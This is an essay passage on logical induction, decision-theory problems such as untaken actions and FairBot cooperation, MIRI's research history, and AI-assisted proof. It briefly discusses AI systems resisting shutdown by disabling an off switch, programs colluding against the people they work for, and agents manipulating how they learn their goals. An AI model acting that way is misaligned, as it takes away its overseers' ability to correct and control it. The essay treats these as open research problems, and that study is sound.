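A logical inductor could also estimate how often a network misbehaves, but it would base the estimate on traders with good records and give no explanation for it. This matters for alignment because a network might behave well in every test for a reason that later stops applying, and the test results would be the same whether or not the reason lasts. An estimator that works from an explanation of the good behaviour could in principle flag a new case that does not fit the explanation.

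ARC also needs such explanations to exist. In 2025 it made a conjecture about random reversible circuits, which turn each string of 3n bits into another without losing information. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has about a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. A random circuit should therefore have about 2ⁿ such cases, or roughly a thousand for n = 10, and is extremely unlikely to have none by chance. ARC conjectures that every circuit with none has a reasonably short explanation that a fast program can check, and that for at least 99 per cent of random circuits the same program would accept no explanation. The conjecture concerns what a single circuit's structure can reveal, unlike the theorems on logical inductors, which concern what a reasoner learns eventually.

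### Good at mathematics without the theory

AI systems have become very good at dealing with unproved mathematical claims. To avoid wasting effort on hopeless approaches, they must often judge which statements are probably true before they can prove them. Their developers gave them this ability by training neural networks rather than building logical inductors, and evidently did not need a theory of such judgements to do so.

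This supports Dewey's and the advisers' view of how advanced AI would develop. It does not contradict Soares, who wanted the theory in order to make AI systems trustworthy. But it removes one way the theory might have influenced practice, because developers do not need it to get good results in mathematics.

Relying on an AI that nobody fully understands is also unusually safe in mathematics. Once a computer has checked every step of a proof, it doesn't matter how the AI found it or how confident it was. No such check exists for many other judgements that people may want to leave to AI, such as whether a plan will have bad side effects or whether a successor system will behave as intended. For these, people have to rely on the system's confidence, and no theorem guarantees that a trained network's confidence is calibrated or that the network can detect when its own judgements are unreliable.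 Logical induction gives precise versions of both properties, but a developer could not use its guarantees to determine whether the network is reliable when a given decision is made.

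## Whether the result helped solve further problems about rational agents

Soares hoped in 2016 that logical induction would lead to progress on other theoretical problems, including those in decision theory. Decision theory is a fair first test because an agent needs beliefs mainly to choose what to do.

### Beliefs about actions the agent will not take

An agent choosing between two actions has to compare what would happen if it took each of them, even though it will take only one. If the agent is a fixed program, the statement that it takes the other action is mathematically false, so the agent can't use logic to work out what that action would have led to. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argued that decision theory needs a way to reason about such "logical counterfactuals", and hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty would help.

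Logical inductors offer a simple way for an agent to choose an action. Before the agent has decided, the inductor usually gives each possible action a nonzero probability, so the agent can calculate each action's expected payoff conditional on taking it. It then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff.

Suppose the agent can take either $5 or $10. Its inductor gives "I take the $10" a probability of 0.001, and "I take the $10 and get nothing" a probability of 0.0009. The agent is therefore 90 per cent sure that it would get nothing if it took the $10, so it expects about $1 from that choice and takes the $5 instead.

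In an ordinary market, a trader would profit from such a bad estimate. Here, the trader would naturally bet on "I get the money" given "I take the $10", which the agent prices at 10 per cent. If the agent took the $10, the trader would gain 90 cents a share. But the agent takes the $5, so the bet is cancelled and the trader gains nothing.

A trader can make a little money by selling "I take the $10 and get nothing", since that sentence is false. "I take the $10" is also false, and selling it is just as profitable, so the criterion pushes both prices towards zero without fixing the ratio between them. If both prices fall by a factor of a thousand, their ratio is unchanged, and the agent still expects $1 from taking the $10.

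*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) showed that this can go on forever. In the construction, one trader starts with most of the market's wealth and uses it to keep the expected value of taking the $10 near zero. Its bets about the $5 are accurate, and its bets about the $10 never count, so it loses no money and can do the same the next day. The other traders are too poor to move the price. The resulting market is a logical inductor, yet an agent using it ends up always taking the $5. Other logical inductors might lead to taking the $10, but the criterion does not guarantee it.

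The error in this example is easy to fix because the agent can prove that taking the $10 yields $10. If the inductor gives probability 1 to whatever the agent has already proved, and its prices are consistent with simple logic, then "I take the $10 and get nothing" has probability zero and the error disappears. The fix doesn't work when the agent can't prove the consequences of a decision and has to learn them from experience, and those are the decisions for which it needs an inductor.

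### Making the agent experiment

The standard remedy is to make the agent try every action occasionally. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes any action whose probability falls below a small threshold, such as 1 per cent. If the inductor gave taking the $10 a probability below the threshold, the agent would take it. As with other sentences that refer to their own price, the probability ends up hovering around the threshold, and the agent takes the neglected action about once in a hundred rounds. The bets on that action then count, and the trader that undervalued the $10 loses its money. The agent learns to take the $10 in all but about 1 per cent of rounds.

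Experimenting can be very dangerous. An agent that takes a fatal action with a probability of one in a million per decision has a 63 per cent chance of dying within a million decisions.

Garrabrant's other objection is that an action taken as an experiment can have different consequences from the same action taken by choice. Suppose the agent keeps the money it takes and also gets a bonus of $100 times the probability its inductor gave to its taking the $5. The agent gets about $104 a round if it nearly always takes the $5, but only about $11 if it nearly always takes the $10. But the inductor can't predict when the agent will experiment, so in experimental rounds the bonus is the same whichever action the agent takes. Taking the $10 therefore earns $5 more in those rounds, so the agent learns to take the $10 and ends up with about $11 a round.

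This is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards people whom it expects to turn down a small sum. Philosophers disagree about whether to take the sum. Causal decision theorists would defend the agent for taking it, since its choice cannot change a bonus that is already fixed. Garrabrant counts the result as a failure because an agent that habitually turned the sum down would be far richer.

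The same flaw affects cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose an agent with a logical inductor plays against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. The agent's experimental defections are unrelated to the opponent's predictions, so defecting gives the agent a better result, and it learns to defect. The opponent learns to expect this and defects too.

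Researchers still see a use for logical induction in such games. *Math for AI safety* discusses FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. FairBot can only tell whether it has found a proof within its time limit, and the survey presents a logical inductor's prices as a way to represent the cases in between. But better predictions of the opponent would not be enough on their own to produce cooperation, because Garrabrant's agent defects even after its predictions have become good. The survey also warns that programs able to read each other's code might collude against the people they work for.

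### An agent that tests promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) solves the $5 and $10 problem by giving up conditional probabilities. Its agent faces an endless series of decisions and sees only the reward for the option it takes. The theory does not define what reward the other options would have given. For each decision, the agent chooses an option and estimates the reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper compares the agent with a list of hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, meets two conditions.

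- In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested that hypothesis by following its advice, and the tests must have gone badly. The total of rewards minus promises in those tests has to fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

Let the $10 be a reward of 1 and the $5 a reward of 0.5. Suppose an agent keeps taking the $5 and estimating 0.5, while one hypothesis recommends the $10 and promises 1. Every test of this hypothesis yields exactly the promised reward, so its record stays at zero, which is never bad enough to justify rejecting it. After finitely many rounds, the agent must therefore estimate 1. Its average reward has to match that estimate, so it must take the $10 nearly all the time.

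A program can build such an agent by holding an auction before each decision. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The agent follows the recommendation of the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much lose their wealth. To give each one further chances, the program pays hypothesis i a small allowance in round n, for example 1/(n × i²). These payments add up to infinity for each hypothesis, but the total paid per round shrinks to zero.

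The auction gives an explicit limit on overconfidence. With these allowances, the program gives out about 24 units in the first million rounds, and the agent's estimates cannot exceed its rewards by more than that in total. This guarantee goes beyond the logical induction criterion, but there is still no deadline by which the agent must find a good hypothesis. The agent also needs much less computation than LIA. It takes only slightly more time per decision than the hypotheses it considers, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some extra time is unavoidable except in trivial cases.

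The theory covers the uncertainty that logical induction was designed for. In one example, the agent chooses between a sure reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to a distant binary digit of pi. Standard decision theory recommends calculating the digit, which may be impossible in practice. If the digits are unpredictable, a BRIA facing a series of such choices learns to take the 0.6. It also learns to turn down the small sum in Newcomb's problem.

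Some pairs of BRIAs learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, even though each agent cares only about the current round. The theory doesn't predict cooperation in general, because other pairs can settle on nearly any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee for itself.

A BRIA also still has to experiment. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a high reward for a fatal action, the agent can keep rejecting that hypothesis only by testing it repeatedly. The tests can become rarer, but the theory assumes that the agent survives all of them.

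Oesterheld and colleagues say that logical induction partly inspired their work, and the two theories share the idea of judging a reasoner against every efficient program. They considered having an agent maximise expected utility using a logical inductor's probabilities, but rejected this because of the problem with untaken actions. Having the agent sometimes act randomly would fix the problem, but they do not think rationality should require that. Their agents make good choices without necessarily having coherent beliefs, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger condition could provide both.

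### No earlier beliefs to return to

Garrabrant's second obstacle arises when an agent knows too much. Suppose the agent knows whether a random bit is 0 or 1, but a powerful predictor does not. The agent takes $5 or $10 as before. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets $100 times the predictor's probability that it would have taken the $5 if the bit had been 0.

| Policy | Payoff if the bit is 0 | Payoff if the bit is 1 | Average |
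|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Take the $5 if the bit is 0, the $10 if it is 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |

An agent that sees a 0 gains nothing by taking the $5, and one that sees a 1 can't affect what it would have done after a 0. An agent with a logical inductor therefore learns to take the $10 every time and averages $10. Poker players face the same difficulty. Folding may be the best play for a weak hand considered alone, but a player who always folds weak hands reveals that the hands they do play are strong.

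Before learning the bit, the agent would want to bind itself to the better policy. Garrabrant considers this a serious problem for alignment theory, because an agent that wants to replace its own method of deciding is hard to understand or predict. Updateless decision theory avoids the problem for ordinary Bayesian agents by having the agent choose the policy that looks best under the probabilities it had before seeing any evidence. But a logical inductor has no such starting point, because its early prices may be absurd and they improve through calculation as well as through evidence. Garrabrant's earlier device, the universal inductor, was meant to supply one but did not work for this purpose.

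An agent that goes back to its earlier beliefs about mathematics must also decide how far back to go. Suppose a stranger says, "I would have given you $100 if the trillionth digit of pi were odd, provided that you would pay me $10 if it were even. It is even." An agent that wants the benefit of such offers should pay. But paying seems foolish if the offer is about the third digit, which most people know is 4.

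One proposal is to use the earlier beliefs to answer new questions, in computing time proportional to the question's length. That is enough for an easy digit but not for the trillionth. LIA cannot do this, because its traders may react to the price of any sentence, so it has to find all of a day's prices together. Under the proposal, traders react only to the prices of sentences no longer than the one they are betting on. A program can then work out what price the early market would have given a sentence it had never priced. The proposal still has technical problems, and nobody has turned it into a complete decision theory.

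### Changing beliefs without a Bayesian update

The missing starting point would matter less if researchers could find a good Bayesian prior for mathematics. One reason to doubt that they could was that someone who chooses which theorems to reveal can push a simple Bayesian's beliefs up and down forever. In *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018), Abram Demski presented a prior by Sam Eisenstat that limits this manipulation.

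The reasoner imagines that somebody draws sentences at random and announces them one by one, skipping any that contradict earlier announcements by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Let μ(φ) be the chance of drawing φ on a given draw, which is above zero for every sentence. The probability of φ is the chance that somebody eventually announces it. As long as the earlier announcements leave φ open, it will come next with a probability of at least μ(φ), and the same holds for "not φ". So

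μ(φ) ≤ P(φ) ≤ 1 − μ(not φ).

If both chances are one in a thousand, nobody can push the reasoner's probability below 0.1 per cent or above 99.9 per cent by choosing what to reveal. The improvement comes from updating on the announcement of a theorem as well as on the theorem itself. This shows that a Bayesian approach to mathematics is less hopeless than it had seemed. But the bounds are very wide, and they give the reasoner no reason to prefer 10 per cent to 50 per cent for a distant digit of pi.

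In *Radical Probabilism* (2020), Demski argued for the opposite response, which is to stop requiring Bayesian updates. The name comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who described someone looking at cloth by candlelight. Their confidence that it is green may rise from 30 to 70 per cent, although they could not name any fact they have become certain of. A standard Bayesian changes beliefs only by becoming certain of something, which Jeffrey thought was too strict.

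Logical inductors are a precise mathematical example of this view. Their prices can change because a trader has gained influence, even if no new theorem has been proved. They still have to meet other conditions, such as not expecting their own beliefs to move in a particular direction. Logical induction has helped by showing that a reasoner can drop Bayesian updating and keep many of its benefits. But this makes Garrabrant's second obstacle harder to remove, because updateless decision theory relies on the prior that radical probabilism gives up.

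### Models that leave things out

An agent in a complicated world also needs to learn from models that describe only part of it. Suppose every second bit in a sequence repeats the one before it, and the other bits follow no known rule. A forecaster should learn to predict the repeated bits even if it never finds a model of the others.

Vanessa Kosoy's *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models* (2017) represents such partial knowledge as a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. In the example, the set contains every distribution under which the second bit of each pair repeats the first. According to the summary of the main theorem in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026), Kosoy constructs a forecaster for any countable family of such models that meets certain conditions. If the true distribution belongs to one of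 the sets, the forecasts almost surely converge to that set. This resembles logical induction in that the forecaster learns any valid pattern in the family without needing a complete theory. The theorem is about prediction and does not provide a theory of action.

Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed one starting in 2020 under the name infra-Bayesianism. Their agent also works with sets of distributions, and it chooses the policy with the best expected result in the worst case its set allows. If it is offered a sure 40 per cent chance of a prize or a chance that could be anywhere from 30 to 80 per cent, it takes the sure 40. The theory can describe predictors that respond to the agent's policy, as in Newcomb's problem. The rule makes the agent cautious, and if its set is too broad, it may turn down good options because of remote possibilities. Infra-Bayesianism is probably the most developed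 theory of agents to have come out of these ideas, but its rule for choosing actions does not come from logical induction.

### Reflective oracles

Researchers who study agents that predict one another often use a different tool, reflective oracles, which MIRI's researchers helped develop before logical induction. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described them in 2015. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability above p, and that program may consult the same oracle.

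A reflective oracle avoids paradox because it can answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the threshold in the query. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the case where random answers are allowed. Logical inductors deal with self-referential sentences in a similar way.

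The two tools make different assumptions about computing power. A reflective oracle immediately gives the correct answer about any program that is certain to halt, including one that calculates a distant digit of pi. Agents with one have almost no logical uncertainty, so the oracle avoids the problem that logical induction was designed to solve. No program can implement a reflective oracle, but Cole Wyeth and colleagues show in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that a program can approach one in the limit. Their construction uses partial oracles, the kth of which answers the first k questions to a precision of 2⁻ᵏ. There may be no way to tell when the program's answers are close to correct, just as there may be no way to tell when a logical inductor's prices are close to their final values.

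Solomonoff's ideal predictor considers only computable hypotheses and is not itself one of them. Kusum's paper uses a reflective oracle, which places the predictor in its own class of hypotheses. If Kusum corrects the predictor's forecasts wherever they break some rule, the corrected version is also in that class. The original predictor can therefore do only slightly worse than the corrected one, by an amount that depends on how many bits it takes to describe the rule.

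This leads to a bound on errors for incomplete models. Let a rule set a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each next bit, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes both limits. If the true source obeys the rule, the expected number of times that the forecast misses the allowed range by more than ε is at most

(K + C) × ln 2 / (2ε²),

where C is a fixed constant. If K + C is 100, for example, the expected number of misses of more than ten percentage points is at most about 3,500. Like the limit on a trader's profits in LIA, this restricts how many errors there are but not when they happen. Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn even the rule about repeated bits, if an adversary uses its own forecasts to choose the other bits.

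Kusum compares these results with logical induction. The oracle-based predictor's average error goes to zero on every sequence, even among only the forecasts in a certain range, as long as there are enough of them. Garrabrant and colleagues proved this kind of convergence for logical inductors only when answers arrive quickly enough. Much of the difference comes from Kusum's easier task, in which the predictor always sees each bit before forecasting the next. Kusum also borrows the 2016 paper's definition of a threshold that rises gradually instead of jumping. Logical induction thus provides concepts and a standard of comparison, but the results depend mathematically on the oracle.

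### The untaken action again

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses oracles in a theory of agents that are part of the world they predict. The researchers, most of them at Google, want to explain how several learning agents can predict each other when each one's behaviour depends on the others' predictions. Their agent has a single model of both its observations and its own actions. If it thinks another agent resembles it, its own choice is evidence about what the other will do, so it can cooperate with an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma.

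A Bayesian agent can rely on its predictions becoming accurate if the true world is among its hypotheses. Here, that world contains other agents with the same kind of predictor, so the hypotheses must include such worlds. Meulemans and colleagues achieve this with reflective oracles, and with a new oracle that answers questions about the predictor's own forecasts. All agents must share one oracle, which amounts to agreeing in advance on how to resolve their predictions of one another. With the new oracle, they must also share a prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

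They cite a survey of these problems by Demski and Garrabrant, but not the 2016 paper on logical induction. They want to know what ideal agents would do after learning to predict each other, not how a reasoner with limited time should guess the result of a calculation, so an oracle suits their purpose better.

They also handle untaken actions differently. Their agent is uncertain which program it is. When it considers taking the $10, it thinks about the possible worlds in which it is a program that takes the $10. Those worlds are not contradictory, so the agent doesn't need logical counterfactuals.

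However, the agent can still have false beliefs about what happens in those worlds. It may believe that any departure from its usual behaviour would be a sign that it is in a world with very low rewards, so it never departs from that behaviour and never discovers its mistake. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic way of behaving, in any deterministic environment, some set of beliefs makes that behaviour look best. This generalises the $5 and $10 problem. It affects even agents that can look up the result of any calculation, so a perfect solution to logical uncertainty would not have removed it.

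The remedy they discuss is again to make the agent explore. Some methods guarantee that an agent will eventually behave optimally in any environment it considers possible. But an agent that explores at random may disable itself. The guarantee would still hold, because every policy is optimal for an agent that can no longer affect anything.

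## Whether the solved problem was typical of those in alignment

Soares and Fallenstein listed six topics in MIRI's 2014 agenda. Four were under highly reliable agents: realistic models of the world, decision theory, logical uncertainty, and "Vingean reflection", which is how an agent can reason about agents smarter than itself. The other two were the specification of values and designs that tolerate their makers' errors. Logical induction has helped with decision theory less than Soares hoped. If the other topics are also unlike logical uncertainty, solving that one problem is weak evidence that the same method will work elsewhere.

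### Five problems from the same research

An agent that rewrites itself needs a reason to trust the new version. It could demand a proof that everything the new version proves is true, but Gödel's theorem prevents this if both versions use the same axioms. The agent could find such a proof for a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the last. Logical induction's theorems on self-trust do not solve this problem. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, reported having "stumbled across a solution" to the original version of it, and left the details to a paper that would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually". In a fundraising post, MIRI called its recent public results in agent foundations relatively small compared to this paper.

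Cooperation between programs that can read each other's code is the best candidate for a second success. A program for the prisoner's dilemma could be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then an extra space in the opponent's code would end the cooperation. FairBot instead cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. In 2014 Barász, Christiano and colleagues proved that two FairBots cooperate, even though each one's cooperation depends on a proof that the other will cooperate. *Math for AI safety*, a survey by the mathematician Lionel Levine, explains the proof, which relies on a theorem by Martin Löb. The theorem states that if the axioms prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true", they also prove φ.

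1. Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If φ has a proof, each FairBot will eventually find the proof it needs and cooperate. The axioms are strong enough to prove this fact about the two programs.
3. The axioms therefore prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, they prove φ, so both programs cooperate.

FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements about the programs. These programs may search for proofs forever. Critch later studied a version that searches only proofs of at most k symbols. Two copies of this version cooperate if k is large enough, but nobody has established how large k has to be.

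The problem of untaken actions, as stated in the agenda, is still open. Theories developed since logical induction either require the agent to experiment or leave out the question of what an untaken action would have led to.

A fourth problem is how to build an agent that accepts correction or shutdown. An agent that gets 10 points for finishing its task and none for being switched off does better by disabling the switch. If its designers instead award 11 points for being off, it will press the switch itself. At exactly 10 points, both outcomes score the same, so the agent has no reason to keep the switch working. In 2018 Soares listed an early statement of this problem, but no solution, among MIRI's contributions, and the problem remains open.

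The fifth problem is how to specify a goal for an agent whose model of the world changes. Someone might define diamond as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms and ask the agent to make as much of it as possible. If the agent later adopts a physics in which atoms are not basic objects, it needs a way to decide what counts as diamond. Levine's survey describes partial progress by John Wentworth and David Lorell, who give conditions under which the hidden variables of one model must translate into those of another that makes the same predictions. This could help an agent carry a concept over to a new model, but people would still have to choose the right concept.

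### Why researchers could solve this one

Garrabrant and colleagues adapted an older standard from the Dutch book argument. But Hacking had called for a weaker version of that standard in 1967, and Eells in 1990, so the standard alone was not enough. Some of the missing ideas were recent. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a 2013 essay by Aaronson, on why philosophers should care about computational complexity, helped inspire them to consider only bookmakers with limited computing power. They also describe their results as extending 2012 work by Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, who had used a similar betting mechanism to design a learning algorithm. The problem may have been ready for a solution in 2016 in a way that others on the agenda were not.

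Decision theory has an equally famous standard, the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If someone's preferences between lotteries meet four conditions, such as that they never go round in a circle, that person chooses as if maximising the average of some measure of value. The theorem takes the lotteries as given, so it assumes that the agent already knows how likely each outcome is for every option. An agent facing the problem of untaken actions has yet to work this out, so the theorem is of little help.

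Impossibility results probably contributed less to the solution than one might expect. Sawin and Demski's theorem showed researchers that they had to give up Gaifman's rule, but Garrabrant was looking for a method that would become coherent in the limit and learn frequencies, which the theorem doesn't rule out. Other problems have impossibility results too, such as Gödel's theorem, which limits how far an agent can trust a successor. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that, without further assumptions, nobody can infer both what an agent wants and what it believes from its behaviour alone, but their theorem doesn't identify the right assumptions. For example, someone who carries an umbrella on a dry day may expect rain or may simply like umbrellas.

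Another possible explanation is that logical uncertainty concerns beliefs, which are easier to study than values. A theorem by Richens and Everitt, which Levine also presents, supports this. It applies to agents that keep choosing well when an experimenter changes their surroundings in many ways. An observer who knows such an agent's goal can recover its model of cause and effect from its choices.

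Suppose a doctor who wants to cure as many patients as possible must choose one of two drugs for a whole group. The first works only on patients with a hidden condition, and the second only on patients without it. An experimenter raises the share of patients with the condition, tells the doctor what the share is, and sees the doctor switch to the first drug at one third. If a and b are the cure rates that the doctor expects in the two kinds of patient, then at that point

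a × 1/3 = b × 2/3,

so the doctor believes the first drug is twice as effective on its patients as the second is on its own. The calculation would be impossible if the observer didn't know what the doctor wanted.

However, the distinction between beliefs and values does not fit all the cases. Logical induction did not solve the problem of untaken actions, which is about beliefs, while the FairBot theorem, which is about actions, has been proved. A better explanation is that problems get solved when the mathematics determines which answers are right. In logical induction, the deductive process eventually settles every provable or refutable sentence, so a trader who was right gets paid. But a bet on what an untaken action would have led to never pays out. In the FairBot problem, the payoffs are part of the game, and anyone can compare them with what the programs do.

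Values have no comparable independent check. People could tell an agent which outcomes they approve of, but the agent may be able to influence their answers, whereas a logical inductor cannot change which sentences have proofs. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) mentions work by Stuart Armstrong and three co-authors on how an agent can manipulate the process by which it learns its goal.

Researchers also made the problem easier by accepting asymptotic guarantees. A logical inductor can be wrong on any finite number of days. An agent with this kind of guarantee about shutdown could refuse to shut down the first thousand times, as long as it eventually complied. An agent that builds a dangerous successor may not get another chance to build a safe one. For these problems, a long-run guarantee leaves out most of what people want from a solution. The FairBot theorem relies on a similar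 simplification, since it lets programs search forever, though Critch's version does without it.

Logical uncertainty was like the other problems in allowing for proof. MIRI's researchers wanted to state all of them mathematically so that a proof could show whether a proposal met the stated conditions, though finding conditions worth meeting was the harder part.

### A question that arrived with its answer

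The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, kept the same statement until Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in November 2026. The problem of logical uncertainty had no fixed statement, and Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that it was "not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution". They proposed the criterion and the algorithm that meets it in the same paper, so they could choose a condition they knew how to satisfy. Someone working on a famous conjecture can't do that.

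But Garrabrant had fixed a definite part of the goal in advance. He was looking for a single algorithm that was coherent in the limit and passed the Benford test, and the team found one. Rob's objection that the criterion is too weak concerns the broader question of whether it also captures good reasoning about mathematics, which takes judgement as well as proof to answer.

Soares wrote in 2018 that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle" and that people were still confused about how to name the alignment problem. He compared progress in naming a problem to electromagnetism, where Michael Faraday recorded his intuitions in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and James Clerk Maxwell later expressed them in three lines. If alignment research is like this, it is normal for a definition to appear together with the first result about it. But physicists could test Maxwell's equations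 by experiment, while researchers have to judge a definition of good reasoning more slowly, by what people manage to do with it.

### What MIRI did next

After the result, MIRI put much of its effort into work outside the agenda. In a 2016 question-and-answer session, MIRI listed logical induction first among its biggest news, followed by the news that half the research team had started work on a separate agenda about machine learning. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* reported that senior staff now thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was likely to arrive sooner than they had believed. MIRI then moved its main effort to new research directions that relied heavily on software engineering.

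Soares still treated logical induction as evidence for the general approach. He included it in a list of conceptual advances MIRI had contributed to, and argued from the list that MIRI was well placed to make more. He also warned potential recruits that if they weren't excited by logical inductors or by MIRI's decision theory, they probably wouldn't like the new work either. But he gave a practical reason for changing methods, which was that MIRI had only known how to speed up its earlier research by hiring "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician", while ordinary good engineers could contribute to the new projects.

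Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, admitted in the same post that the excitement about logical induction could look strange from outside. The work involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering, yet MIRI had tried "paranoidly" to make sure it wasn't dangerous before releasing it. Salamon said MIRI's efforts would have seemed "mostly inane" without the idea that people first need to become less confused.

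By the end of 2020, Soares considered that the research directions MIRI began in 2017, the project he had been most excited about, had "largely failed". This judgment didn't cover agent foundations. He didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, but he thought progress had been too slow given how soon AGI might arrive. In the update that reported this, MIRI chose Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames", both agent foundations research, as its most interesting public work of the year. Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment.

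In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It judged that the field had made little technical progress relative to what was needed, "including at MIRI". Soares and Yudkowsky had gone further, and thought that people should not attempt technical alignment at all until they had found a way to enhance human intelligence. One colleague at MIRI disagreed, and argued in a footnote that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer term, and that it could use its experience in agent foundations to develop theories useful to regulators.

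That June, MIRI (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave to work independently. It praised their "stellar work", but said that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such research would produce significant results in time. A commenter on the MIRI (2024) newsletter, apparently a member of staff, wrote that the leadership lacked "enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations" to keep supporting it. That December, MIRI (2024) wrote that its alignment research had begun to decline in late 2020 and 2021.

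Neither the January strategy nor the June announcement mentions logical induction, so MIRI's leaders do not seem to have counted the result against the approach. They gave up the approach mainly for lack of time. Garrabrant's group took 22 months from its first meetings to the discovery of the criterion, which is quick for a problem that scholars had known about since 1950. At that pace, one team would need about nine years for the agenda's other five topics, even if each were as tractable as logical induction. In a poll in autumn 2023, the median estimate among MIRI's researchers was nine years until AGI.

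A reader of the January update thought this pessimism was premature, because perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment and great conceptual advances, such as Einstein's in 1905, often look sudden. The criterion was also discovered suddenly, but only after nearly two years of work on well-defined versions of the problem. Someone working on values or shutdown would first need similarly well-defined problems to work on.

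MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. These gifts and other recent donations roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. MIRI could now hire with more confidence, but it had appealed to donors on the basis of its efforts to warn people about superintelligence.

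### Cheap proofs and the search for definitions

The 2016 paper opens with the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a claim that has "quite a bit of evidence" but no proof. Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge had found a proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026), who maintain the language and its main library, certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. If AI can also speed up research on ideal reasoning, MIRI's main reason for abandoning that research becomes weaker.

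Levine's survey offers some evidence that it can. In July 2026 Levine had a model called Fable write about 200 pages of open problems in AI safety in a single night, and asked another model, Sol, to check which were really open, well posed and plausibly relevant to safety. The problems that passed became the basis of a public collection. While checking a problem about FairBot, Sol found a gap in the proof Critch published in 2019 and suggested a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis. Duclaux and colleagues have proved a version of the theorem in Lean and built an automated system that writes proofs of cooperation for pairs of programs.

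Such tools might have shortened the months that Garrabrant's group spent on the Benford test and on tidying the finished theory. With fast proofs, researchers could propose a hundred criteria, learn what each one implies, and check for unwelcome consequences before publishing. A good system might have found within hours that no fixed set of probabilities satisfies the logical induction criterion, a fact that Diffractor pointed out only later.

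But the most important step in the discovery of logical induction was thinking of the right criterion. Once Garrabrant had it, he and Taylor proved the main result the same day, so a faster prover could have saved them only a few hours at that point. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a given statement, but people still have to decide whether it is the statement they wanted. Levine imagines an AI tool that gives a mathematician a correct proof of something weaker than intended. Rob had much the same complaint about logical induction, and proving more theorems about the same criterion faster would not have answered it.

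AI systems might also learn to propose good definitions. Fable's open problems are a start, since a model wrote them and another could filter out many bad ones. But Sol's judgement that a problem is relevant to safety isn't guaranteed in the way that a proof checked in Lean is. AI progress also affects both sides of MIRI's calculation, because the systems that would speed up this research are also a sign that less time is left for it.

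The ability to prove theorems easily is most useful where someone has already worked out the definitions, and *Math for AI safety* mostly offers mathematicians problems of that kind. Levine wants AI systems that people can understand and steer, and that cooperate with humans and one another. Of the survey's eight main open problems, one concerns FairBot, another is to determine how many experiments it takes to recover an agent's model of the world, and the other six are about neural networks. None involves finding a better version of logical induction.

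One problem comes from an experiment that trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to move right instead of looking for the coin. Levine reduces the game to one dimension, puts the coin in a random place in a small share of training rounds, and asks how likely a two-layer network is to still learn to move right. For linear policies, the simplest kind, a theorem shows that the answer depends on how the inputs are encoded and not on the random numbers that training starts from. The answer is unknown even for networks with two units in their hidden layer.

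Anyone could judge a solution to this problem, as with the Riemann hypothesis. The hard part would be showing that the solution helps us understand much larger systems. Logical induction has almost the opposite weakness, since it covers every efficient pattern of reasoning but gives us little information about any particular machine.

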